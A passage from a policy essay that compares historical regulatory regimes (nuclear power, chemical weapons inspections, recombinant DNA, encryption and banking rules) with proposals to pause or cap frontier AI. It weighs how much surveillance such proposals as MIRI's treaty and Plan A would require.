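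The effects seem to have spread abroad. Heninger notes that countries still building reactors use designs that engineers developed before 1970. A 2-megawatt experimental reactor in China, for instance, follows the design of an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969.

Inspectors work permanently at American nuclear plants, and employees with access to sensitive areas go through background checks and drug tests, but the public does not. No accident at an American nuclear power station is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, but much of the electricity that reactors might have made came from coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If that is anywhere near right, building fewer reactors led to a great many deaths. Nuclear regulation is a strong precedent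 for the fear that AI rules would block something useful, but not for the fear that they would create a police state.

### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends international inspectors into private factories, most of which make ordinary products. Each member country declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The convention's Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few uses apart from weapons, and Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with more industrial uses. Countries must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals. According to India's national authority, NACWC, inspectors there check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they may give as little as 24 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 1 site.

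The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system from The Hague. At the end of 2024, 5,072 plants in 80 countries were open to inspection, and the OPCW inspected 200 sites that year (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 sites but only about 3% of the ordinary organic chemical plants. At that rate, each of those plants would be inspected about once every 32 years. The average inspection took 11 inspector-days, equivalent to four people working for just under three days.

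Light inspection leaves gaps. Inspectors took samples for analysis at only 6 of the 200 sites. They recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance, but after 108 visits they recommended that the country give more information in its declarations. Trade records were much worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. Before the pandemic, the organisation carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it plans to return to that number in 2027. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that travel costs and worsening security may prevent the organisation from completing even the 210 planned for 2026.

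The treaty has still achieved a lot. By July 2023 the organisation had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, about 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category from eight countries. Secretive countries have tolerated the inspectors, and China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

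The word "declared" matters because Syria, which joined in 2013, gave up the weapons it admitted to having, but its government deliberately left out large parts of the programme and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors have identified 26 problems in Syria's declarations since 2014, of which only 7 were resolved by March 2026, and more than 100 locations may have been involved. When a team arrived at a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard. The inspectors also have no right to make regular checks on stocks of tear gas, which countries may keep for policing but not use in war. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that laboratories found one type of tear gas in battlefield samples from Ukraine.

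So the regime failed by doing too little, mostly where a government was hiding something. It has had little effect on people outside the chemical industry. In Britain, the law applies to universities and individuals only if they work with certain toxic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

American prosecutors once tried to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention much more broadly. They charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements it after she spread irritant chemicals on the car door and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in Bond's favour, and most of the justices held that the law didn't cover such an ordinary local crime.

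### The gene-splicing moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. One precaution was to use bacteria bred to be unable to survive outside the laboratory.

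The moratorium was voluntary, so it was not regulation in the sense used here. The US government's 1976 guidelines came closer, because laboratories that ignored them risked losing federal grants. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. It halted some experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them, and then passed its own ordinance.

Researchers kept testing whether the fears were justified. In one set of experiments they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the combination far less infectious than the virus. Officials relaxed the guidelines from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. Some scientists had lost a few months' work and taken expensive precautions for several years, but the public hardly noticed.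 James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the precautions had been a mistake.

Regulators could relax these rules because harmless experiments gave them evidence that larger ones were safe. The field was also small, and its scientists mostly knew one another and depended on grants and journals. None of this restrained the Soviet military. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on developing the weapons after signing it.

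### Why America gave up on controlling encryption

American officials wanted to be able to break the codes of foreign governments and criminals, so for years they generally allowed companies to export only weak encryption. In the 1990s this often meant a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using about 120 workstations. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which would have taken him longer than the age of the universe to find.

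US export controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program as a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The rules were mainly protecting American companies' foreign competitors, and judges were beginning to accept Daniel Bernstein's argument that code is speech. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

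The controls on exporting encryption targeted companies but weakened the security of anyone who used the software those companies sold abroad. The damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys. Officials had a point about criminals, who now use strong encryption too, but the restrictions were a very bad way to stop them.

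### Bank accounts

Since 1970, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress hasn't adjusted that threshold for inflation. Because $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $80,000 in today's money, the rule has come to cover much smaller transactions without a vote to extend it. Later laws required banks to report suspicious behaviour and check the identity of every new customer. In the 2023 financial year, banks sent the Treasury about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

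Officials inspect banks, which in turn monitor their customers. The Supreme Court made this easier in 1976 by ruling that customers have no constitutional right to keep their bank records from the government. The data company LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, estimates that fighting financial crime costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. Yet in 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, though the checks may also deter an unknown number of crimes.

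Banking regulation shows how easily a rule that looks narrow can become broad. The government inspects only a few thousand banks, yet through them it learns about the finances of nearly every adult. The country is still plainly not totalitarian, but people who care about privacy have good reason to dislike the system.

### What makes a regime intrusive

| Regime | Who is inspected | Main costs | What it achieved | Reach outside the activity |
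|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Manufacturers, airlines, pilots | Under $2 billion a year for the FAA's safety office, plus compliance | Flying about 39 times safer, partly through better technology | Searches of every passenger, to stop hijackers |
| Prescribed controlled drugs | Factories, pharmacies, doctors | Paperwork and shortages | A legal medical supply, but also the opioid disaster | Databases of patients' prescriptions |
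| War on drugs | Users, dealers, travellers | About $40 billion a year in federal money, including treatment | Dearer drugs, but over 100,000 overdose deaths in 2023 | Raids, street searches, identity checks for cold medicine |
| Drug approval | Drug companies | Up to $2.6 billion to develop a drug | Kept thalidomide off the market, delayed good drugs | Patients can't freely buy unapproved drugs |
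| Civil nuclear power | Reactor owners and their staff | Very expensive reactors, more coal | A good safety record, little new building | Higher bills and dirtier air |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5,072 private plants, plus military sites | 2,223 inspector-days at industrial sites in 2024 | Destruction of all declared stockpiles, but Syria cheated | Very little |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Laboratories with federal grants | Months of delay, years of precautions | No known disaster, and rules that officials later relaxed | Almost none |
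| Encryption export controls | Software exporters | Lost sales, weak security | Slowed the spread of strong encryption, then collapsed | Anyone using the weakened software |
| Bank identity checks | Banks | $61 billion a year in the US and Canada | Seizure of less than 1% of laundered money | Nearly everyone with an account |

Having only a few sites makes inspection easy, but it doesn't guarantee that regulation will stay narrow. Pharmacies greatly outnumber banks, yet officials learn more about the average person's life through bank rules. The scope of regulation depends more on whether officials want to know what a producer is doing or what its customers are doing. Aviation rules applied only to the industry until the government began to worry about passengers.

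An activity is easier to regulate when it depends on a scarce input, because a regulator can watch the few people who have it. Reactor fuel is hard to make, so controlling it affects almost nobody else, but pseudoephedrine was in millions of bathroom cabinets, so controlling it affected many ordinary people. Software is harder still to control, because anyone with a copy can give away more without losing their own.

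Strong demand is dangerous mainly when people have no legal way to satisfy it. Many people want to fly, but they can use licensed airlines and gain nothing from illegal ones. Cocaine users have no legal alternative, so banning the drug created an illegal industry for the police to pursue. Geneticists in 1974 could work on something else for a few months, and their moratorium did not need police enforcement.

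### Heninger and the police-state prediction

Several writers have predicted that stopping AI for a long time would require a tyranny or end in disaster. Heninger quotes Matthew Barnett, who warned of a police state, and Nora Belrose, who fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated a more than 50% chance that a world without advanced AI would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

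Heninger compares them to somebody in 1978 who hears that America will build almost no nuclear plants for the next 45 years. To explain this, that person might imagine a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. In fact, a regulator made the plants too expensive, and everybody else carried on with their lives. Heninger thinks something equally boring could happen to AI.

He supports this with other technologies that people have held back. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate. Regulators have nearly stopped trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and nobody has tested a bomb more powerful than the Soviet one of 1961. China arrested the researcher who edited the genes of human babies.

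Heninger's list includes nuclear explosions for construction among the ideas nobody developed, but the Soviet Union set off dozens of them, one of which made a lake. He also looked for technologies that people had restrained, so the list can't show how often restraint works. But it only has to show that a democracy can stop a promising technology without becoming a police state, and nuclear power alone is enough for that.

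Barnett and Belrose worry that research would move to countries with looser rules. Heninger replies that new inventions tend to come from a few cities with skilled people, investors and reliable courts, and that when regulation shuts down one of these hubs, the work usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. He thinks it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it. This favours acting early, and it means a limit on future models would be easier to enforce than a ban on models people have already downloaded.

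He accepts that AI differs from reactors in some ways. Researchers can work on it remotely, a finished system is easy to send anywhere, and AI might make whoever adopts it very rich. He answers that politicians hear similar promises about every new technology and can't tell which are true. This answer was more convincing in 2023, before so many people used AI at work. His better point is that at several stages of making AI hardware, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. He also expects improvements in training methods to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent go elsewhere. If so, secret projects would catch up more slowly than Carlsmith's estimate implies.

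Most of Heninger's examples lasted about 50 years, and he says they are much weaker evidence about a pause of 1,000 years. Barnett has argued that ordinary regulation might sustain a pause for 50 years but not for 1,000. Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better, because an institution lasts only if each new generation is persuaded to maintain it. Caplan's account of how the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died supports this view. But most people now alive would die during a 50-year pause, so it could be a terrible loss for them even if it didn't lead to a dystopia.

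The most serious objection is that all this history comes from a time when watching people was expensive. A government that wanted to search every home needed enormous numbers of police officers, who had to be paid and sometimes refused orders. If cheap AI systems could analyse every camera and drones could patrol whole cities, officials could enforce bans that were hopeless to enforce before. They would also have less reason to fear an uprising, and that fear may have restrained past governments more than people realised.

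Banking suggests this objection is right about costs. Once computers made it practical to check millions of accounts, governments did so. It is much less clear that AI rules would be to blame for more surveillance. Cheap surveillance would help a government enforce any law, including laws against dissent, whether or not it regulated AI. A cap on frontier AI might even delay some surveillance tools. Still, the mildness of nuclear regulation does not guarantee that a ban on AI would be mild.

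### Which cases AI resembles

Training a frontier model today is most like building airliners, running reactors and making chemicals. A few companies do it in large buildings, with expensive equipment that most people have no use for. It is disputed whether officials could track AI chips as well as they track uranium, but they wouldn't need to inspect the public to find the largest data centres. These precedents suggest that the main dangers of regulating frontier developers are delay, high costs, officials captured by industry and cheating by governments. The recombinant DNA rules are an encouraging sign that restrictions can end, but AI companies have far more money at stake than geneticists did in 1974, and it may not be possible to run the most worrying AI experiments safely on a small scale.

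Open-weight models are already closer to encryption, because people can copy them across borders as they copied PGP. A rule that made AI companies report on their customers would resemble the bank rules, and could become very intrusive even if it applied to only five companies.

If people could train or run dangerously capable models on home computers, aviation and nuclear power would no longer be much of a guide. The necessary hardware would be common, there would be billions of sites, and many users would want what the law forbade. Governments have faced that situation with encryption, which they gave up trying to restrict, and with drugs, which they have spent decades searching people for. They could give up on encryption because the consequences were tolerable. If they believed a program on somebody's laptop could kill millions of people, they would be much more likely to search laptops.

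## How much surveillance it would take to control AI

For now, training frontier AI takes a building full of AI chips, so a government has no reason to search laptops for it. Matthew Barnett, who debated the costs of a pause with Kokotajlo, argued in 2023 that this won't last because training gets cheaper every year. To keep advanced AI from existing, he argued, a government would have to watch smaller and smaller groups, and eventually everyone.

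### Barnett's police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett put the chance of a ban with no end date at between 10% and 50%, counting any that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected governments to keep extending even a temporary pause, since nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it might cause a sudden jump in what AI could do, which officials would be nervous about allowing.

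Barnett thought countries would have a very strong incentive to cheat. If AI can do most human work, a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, which have much less to gain. He concluded that a long ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. The comparison with tax havens is a bit unfair, because a country can become one by passing a statute, whereas an AI haven would have to get thousands of chips from a few companies in countries that supported the ban. But this obstacle disappears if training needs only a few chips, so Barnett's argument depends mostly on how much training costs.

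To estimate how cheap training could get, he used Joe Carlsmith's median estimate of the human brain's computing power, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain reaches adult competence on roughly 10²⁴ operations. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. If chip prices have since fallen by 30% a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives, the same amount now costs about $340,000.

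Nobody knows how to build human-level AI with that little computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, reports in its *Summary* of a proposed treaty that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computing. None of those models could do everything a person can. The brain shows that intelligence is possible with little computing, but people would have to find much better training methods before they could build such an AI.

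The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so Barnett thought that even if a worldwide ban raised chip prices by 1,000%, they might return to their original level within a decade. Training methods were improving even faster. By one estimate he cited, the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. These improvements come mostly from small experiments and published papers, so a government trying to stop them would have to police what people tell one another.

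He concluded that a global police state might be the only way to make a pause last more than a few decades, and he quoted Bostrom's passage on the "freedom tag" to show what that could be like. He worried that the damage would outlast the ban, much as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany.

Barnett called this conclusion uncertain and said that people who want a pause don't necessarily want a police state. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think there was good enough evidence of one. He also wrote that many other forms of AI regulation might be desirable, so his argument doesn't support objections to an audit law.

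### From a billion dollars to a million

Barnett didn't say when the police state would become necessary, but a simple sum gives a rough idea. Suppose a dangerous capability costs C to train today, and B is a cost so low that inspectors couldn't keep track of everyone who could afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years until it reaches B is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

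If a capability costs $1 billion and inspectors lose track of it once it costs $1 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before they lose track. If chip prices fall by 30% a year and nothing else changes, each year's cost is 0.7 times the previous year's, so f is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.91) by that of 1.43 (0.357) gives about 19 years.

Better methods make this time much shorter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. That is close to the halving every eight months that Carlsmith cites. The table also includes a sixfold rate, to show the effect of faster improvement. It also gives the time until the cost falls to $10,000, which a determined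 hobbyist could afford.

| What changes each year | f | Years until $1 billion becomes $1 million | Years until it becomes $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices fall 30%, methods stand still | 1.43 | 19 | 32 |
| Methods improve threefold, chip prices stand still | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Chip prices fall 30%, methods improve threefold | 4.29 | 5 | 8 |
| Chip prices fall 30%, methods improve sixfold | 8.57 | 3 | 5 |

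Holding chip prices steady would delay the million-dollar version by only a year or two, while stopping improvements in methods would delay it by more than a decade. If chip prices kept falling and methods kept improving, even Barnett's 1,000% increase in chip prices would delay it by less than two years.

These dates are very approximate. An industry that spends billions of dollars on experiments achieved the threefold rate, and Heninger expects progress to slow sharply once the money goes elsewhere. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold. The cost of a dangerous capability is also unknown. If it were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the time in the third row would be about three years longer.

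### MIRI's treaty and its ban on research

A cap on the size of training runs stops working when people can get the same results from smaller ones. This is the main reason some campaigners want to restrict research as well as data centres. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would restrict both.

America and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers couldn't train either of them from scratch again. They could keep using models they already had.

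Anyone who had chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. If each chip performed a typical 400 trillion or so useful operations a second, the cluster would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. An ordinary gamer would be well below the limit, but a small AI company might not be.

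At a threefold yearly improvement, however, a run of 10²² operations would be as good in a little over four years as one of 10²⁴ is today. People could then do what the treaty was written to prevent, without needing anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues say that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

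So Scher and colleagues would instead forbid research on subjects such as more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain legal. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Officials would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret projects.

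Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defend a similar ban on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why a research ban?* they guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the police to deal with the other 0.1%. If 20,000 people had the skills, that would be 20 offenders. But the police wouldn't know in advance which 20, so they would have reason to watch many of the others. That would take much less surveillance than a freedom tag for everybody, but it would be very intrusive for the people being watched, whose job is largely to think and talk. The number of people to watch could also grow as AI systems help less skilled people do research.

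On the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* with "By acting soon." Modern training needs many specialised chips working close together, a few manufacturers produce those chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells some of the essential machinery. Governments could therefore cut off the supply without installing anything on personal computers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that this was already harder in 2025 than it would have been in 2020. However, if governments acted soon, they would have to do so before they could be sure of the danger.

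Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* by saying that governments already ban dangerous technologies, and that banning one more won't bring totalitarianism any more than nuclear treaties did. They say the ban would apply to governments too. But they concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. The table gives a similar timeline for a capability that now costs $1 billion.

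The nuclear comparison works well for a treaty about data centres, but less well for the ban on research. American law does restrict the publication of nuclear weapons designs, as the *Progressive* case showed, but those designs have few uses besides weapons. A method that makes AI training cheaper would probably help hospitals and translators too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some freedom would be lost. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they suggest a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person, half the number in the treaty, and say this brings them no joy.

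Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence first would have far more power than an inspector. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control shared between countries as safeguards. According to MIRI's summary of the treaty, however, details of the tests on new models would be secret unless the director-general decided that releasing them would reduce the chance of extinction. The treaty would also permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, which is much more force than most arms treaties authorise.

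The drafters expect the halt might have to last for decades, but MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, don't think anyone could maintain it permanently. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they argue that researchers would eventually find more efficient methods or somebody would get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity where it is forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They plan to use the time to make future researchers more intelligent through biotechnology, so that those researchers can build superintelligence safely. Barnett and MIRI therefore largely agree about a permanent ban, but disagree about whether a few decades would be enough and whether anybody would lift the restrictions afterwards.

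### Plan A

Plan A would use less coercion than MIRI's treaty. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads. In the scenario, which describes what its authors think should happen, America and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies keep making better models in the meantime, but only up to a limit that rises over time.

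The plan requires more than a register of data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies would need government permission to resell AI chips, and every data centre would have to be very secure against hackers. Any centre that trained models would publish the size of its training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that it was running the software it claimed. The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either America or China halt them at any time. Until engineers had developed it, the two countries would rely on cruder off switches.

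The surveillance would apply to few sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. They put the initial cost of the verification equipment at several billion dollars and say it would add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did, so there would be no single world regulator.

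The remaining 1% could still matter. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. They propose that governments search for existing chips, because some owners won't come forward and neither America nor China will believe that the other has declared everything. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team behind the plan disagreed about secret projects while writing it and still has substantial uncertainty about them.

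People could also try to evade the rules by linking ordinary devices. The plan estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander adds that the largest successful attempt to train a model across scattered sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. A government might be able to use 5% of the world's phones and computers, but it couldn't do so secretly.

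The estimate will change as the number of devices grows and methods improve. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. The plan suggests that governments could then limit production with tradable permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Buyers wouldn't need a licence under either measure. Alexander doesn't discuss how better methods would affect the estimate. If methods improved threefold a year, then after three years people could train a model as good as today's best with 0.2–0.4% of the world's devices.

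Plan A might speed this up, because it would require companies to publish their research so that others could compete with them. MIRI would forbid publishing much of the same research. A defender of Plan A can reply that licensed companies would have better models by then, and could use them to defend everyone else against whatever people built in secret. That is plausible if defence is usually easier than attack. But MIRI thinks it overwhelmingly likely that AI will lead to at least one technology, such as a biological weapon, for which defence isn't easier than attack.

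### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it wouldn't involve searching for old ones. Alexander accepts that the ban is a real loss of freedom but doubts there would be much left to ban. The latest open-weight models already cost over $100 million to train, and if the models of 2030 cost $10 billion, companies may not want to give them away. Most of these models come from China, whose government could tell its companies to stop.

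The requirement to publish research is meant to compensate for this. Any company with enough chips could reproduce a rival's model, so no government could censor AI by pressuring one supplier. Alexander is less hopeful. He warns that a government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he expects nearly all of those companies to obey. Some people would get around the block with software that disguises their location.

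The ban's start date may cause more trouble than the ban itself. In July Alexander thought open-weight models might match Claude Fable, the model the government had briefly banned, within 6–12 months. If he is right, people will have years to download models of that quality before the ban begins. Scher and colleagues observe that once somebody has trained an AI that can do catastrophic harm, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. With an open-weight model, controlling use would mean searching private computers. Unless the ban began before a dangerous model appeared, it would accomplish little without these searches.

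### Alexander's defence and the January chip rules

Alexander argues that critics exaggerate Plan A's effect on freedom because they don't compare it with existing rules. He estimates that the plan would move the AI chip industry from about the middle of the range for regulatory burden to the 95th percentile. This estimate combines quite different guesses: his own (40th percentile to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). Under any of them, the industry would face an annoying amount of paperwork.

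He adds that companies already watch what people say to AI. OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account after posts about gun violence, months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. Plan A, by contrast, calls for consumer AI services to keep no record of what people ask. His point is a good reply to anyone who thinks conversations with AI are private now, but it doesn't justify new surveillance, since a government can make a bad situation worse.

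Alexander also lists five rules that sound intrusive and says the Trump administration quietly enacted all of them in January 2026. The rules he describes require, among other things, that chipmakers check their customers' identities and make sure those customers check the identities of their own customers, and that an outside laboratory test the chips. He thinks people are judging Plan A by a different standard, since nobody called these rules a dystopia.

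The rule the Commerce Department issued that month was much narrower than this suggests. It concerned licences to export certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such licences, and the rule let them consider applications case by case. An exporter had to show, among other conditions, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers and had adequate security, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips independently. These conditions did not apply to chipmakers selling to American cloud companies.

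Alexander mentions later in the essay that the rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, but his list reads as if they applied to every customer. The rules show that the government can attach detailed conditions to the sale of AI chips without creating a police state. They are weaker evidence about a domestic register, because Americans have long accepted controls on exports to rivals that they wouldn't accept on their own purchases.

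### Whether inspectors can check chips without reading what people write

The forum author dsj, who advised the American government on chip export controls, objects to the common comparison between AI chips and uranium. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, dsj points out that uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure a power station isn't supplying a bomb factory without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because people use them for a huge number of things. To find the dangerous uses, inspectors would have to look at the harmless ones too.

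Dsj, who knows the subject well, spent months looking for a technical way to identify dangerous uses of chips while keeping all other uses private. Dsj hoped to find one, but concluded that it probably doesn't exist. Dsj still accepts some export controls and some rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, and objects mainly to severe control of the world's chip supply.

Some controls don't require anyone to monitor how people use the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report their location reliably, and others that would limit how many chips an owner can link together, which would make very large training runs difficult without revealing anything about the work. So dsj's objection is weak against a register and much stronger against rules about particular uses, such as MIRI's requirement that inspectors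 confirm nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that the better mechanisms are at an early stage and that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

The blogger 1a3orn thinks that Plan A would give governments far too much access to what people ask AI. Its inspectors would attach optical taps to data centres, which would make it technically easy to read the traffic in plain text. Plan A expects people to use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that could read all of that would know more about its opponents than any secret police force in history.

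The plan promises privacy to some users, but 1a3orn thinks the promise is weak. Worldwide, computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody would store their data. Up to another 100 million could offer a guarantee that holds only with some probability, and up to another 100 billion would offer none. If the world reached all three limits, only about a millionth of this computing power would offer full privacy. America and China could each halt the other's chips if it broke the main agreement, but neither government would face a similar penalty for violating its own citizens' privacy. 1a3orn expects governments to keep the inspections and drop the privacy guarantee.

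1a3orn argues that open-weight models are the best protection against this, since people can run them on hardware they control or pay a small company that specialises in privacy. The models would help even people who never used them, because if many innocent people use private AI, a government can't treat privacy as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion can switch to it. People make the same argument for strong encryption.

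One of the plan's authors replied that the surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, which would leave fewer companies and countries at the frontier and less public knowledge of how they train their models. He also conceded that the plan would still work fairly well if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more private computing. He accepted that terrorists would probably use open models to engineer diseases eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

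Another reader asked whether the American government couldn't already read conversations on company servers. It can, but usually only by making a legal demand that the company can contest. Direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle. This seems to be the most serious objection to Plan A as written, and an enforceable guarantee of privacy in the deal could answer much of it.

1a3orn also doubts that America and China would give each other the power to switch off their chips, because each could then cripple the other's economy. Whether an AI project had become dangerous would be a matter of expert opinion, whereas radar can detect a nuclear missile. A government might also use the switch for some unrelated advantage. If neither country accepts the switch, both may want more inspectors and spies instead.

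### Togelius and personal computing

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks AI rules would have to reach home computers from the start. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), he observes that today's AI consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which any computer can do. A rule aimed at one method would push researchers towards others. If lawmakers limited the number of parameters in a model, for instance, people might link many small models together or keep the knowledge in an ordinary database. Togelius concludes that a regulator would have to keep changing its definition of AI and would need the power to inspect whatever people do on their own devices.

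He is right that any computer can do the operations, but the number of operations matters a great deal. A laptop doing 10 trillion useful operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A regulator who counts total computing also doesn't need to know which method a developer uses, as long as the dangerous methods need a lot of computing.

Togelius's argument is better against a long ban, because a method that needs much less computing would get under any such threshold. Scher and colleagues share this worry and would extend their research restrictions to other approaches if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. That comes rather close to the constantly changing definition he warned about. His point about storage is also important for open-weight models. A typical desktop has enough room to hold even the largest AI model,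 he says, so storing a copy takes far less equipment than training one. (Running it quickly may take more.)

Togelius doesn't believe that AI could threaten humanity, so he sees no benefit in the surveillance. He would forbid governments to regulate large models at all, because he thinks freedom of speech includes a freedom to compute. But he accepts rules for products based on what they do, such as scoring people's credit or detecting cancer. A company could comply with such rules without anyone looking at its customers' computers.

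### How far each measure would have to reach

The table uses the threefold rate for methods and the 30% fall in chip prices. Its times are for a capability that costs $1 billion to train today.

| Measure | Whom officials would have to inspect or watch | How long that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, disclosure and audits | Developers, mainly through their records | No obvious limit, because these measures don't depend on stopping everybody |
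| Licences for frontier developers | A few companies with large data centres | As long as the newest models need such data centres |
| A cap on training, backed by a chip register | Chip makers, cloud firms and data centres | About 5 years before a small company could evade it, and 8 before a hobbyist could |
| The same cap with a ban on research into better methods | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers as well | About 19 years and 32 years if the ban works, longer if chips also stop getting cheaper |
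| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Eventually, anyone with a computer | No fixed time, since the watching would have to keep increasing |
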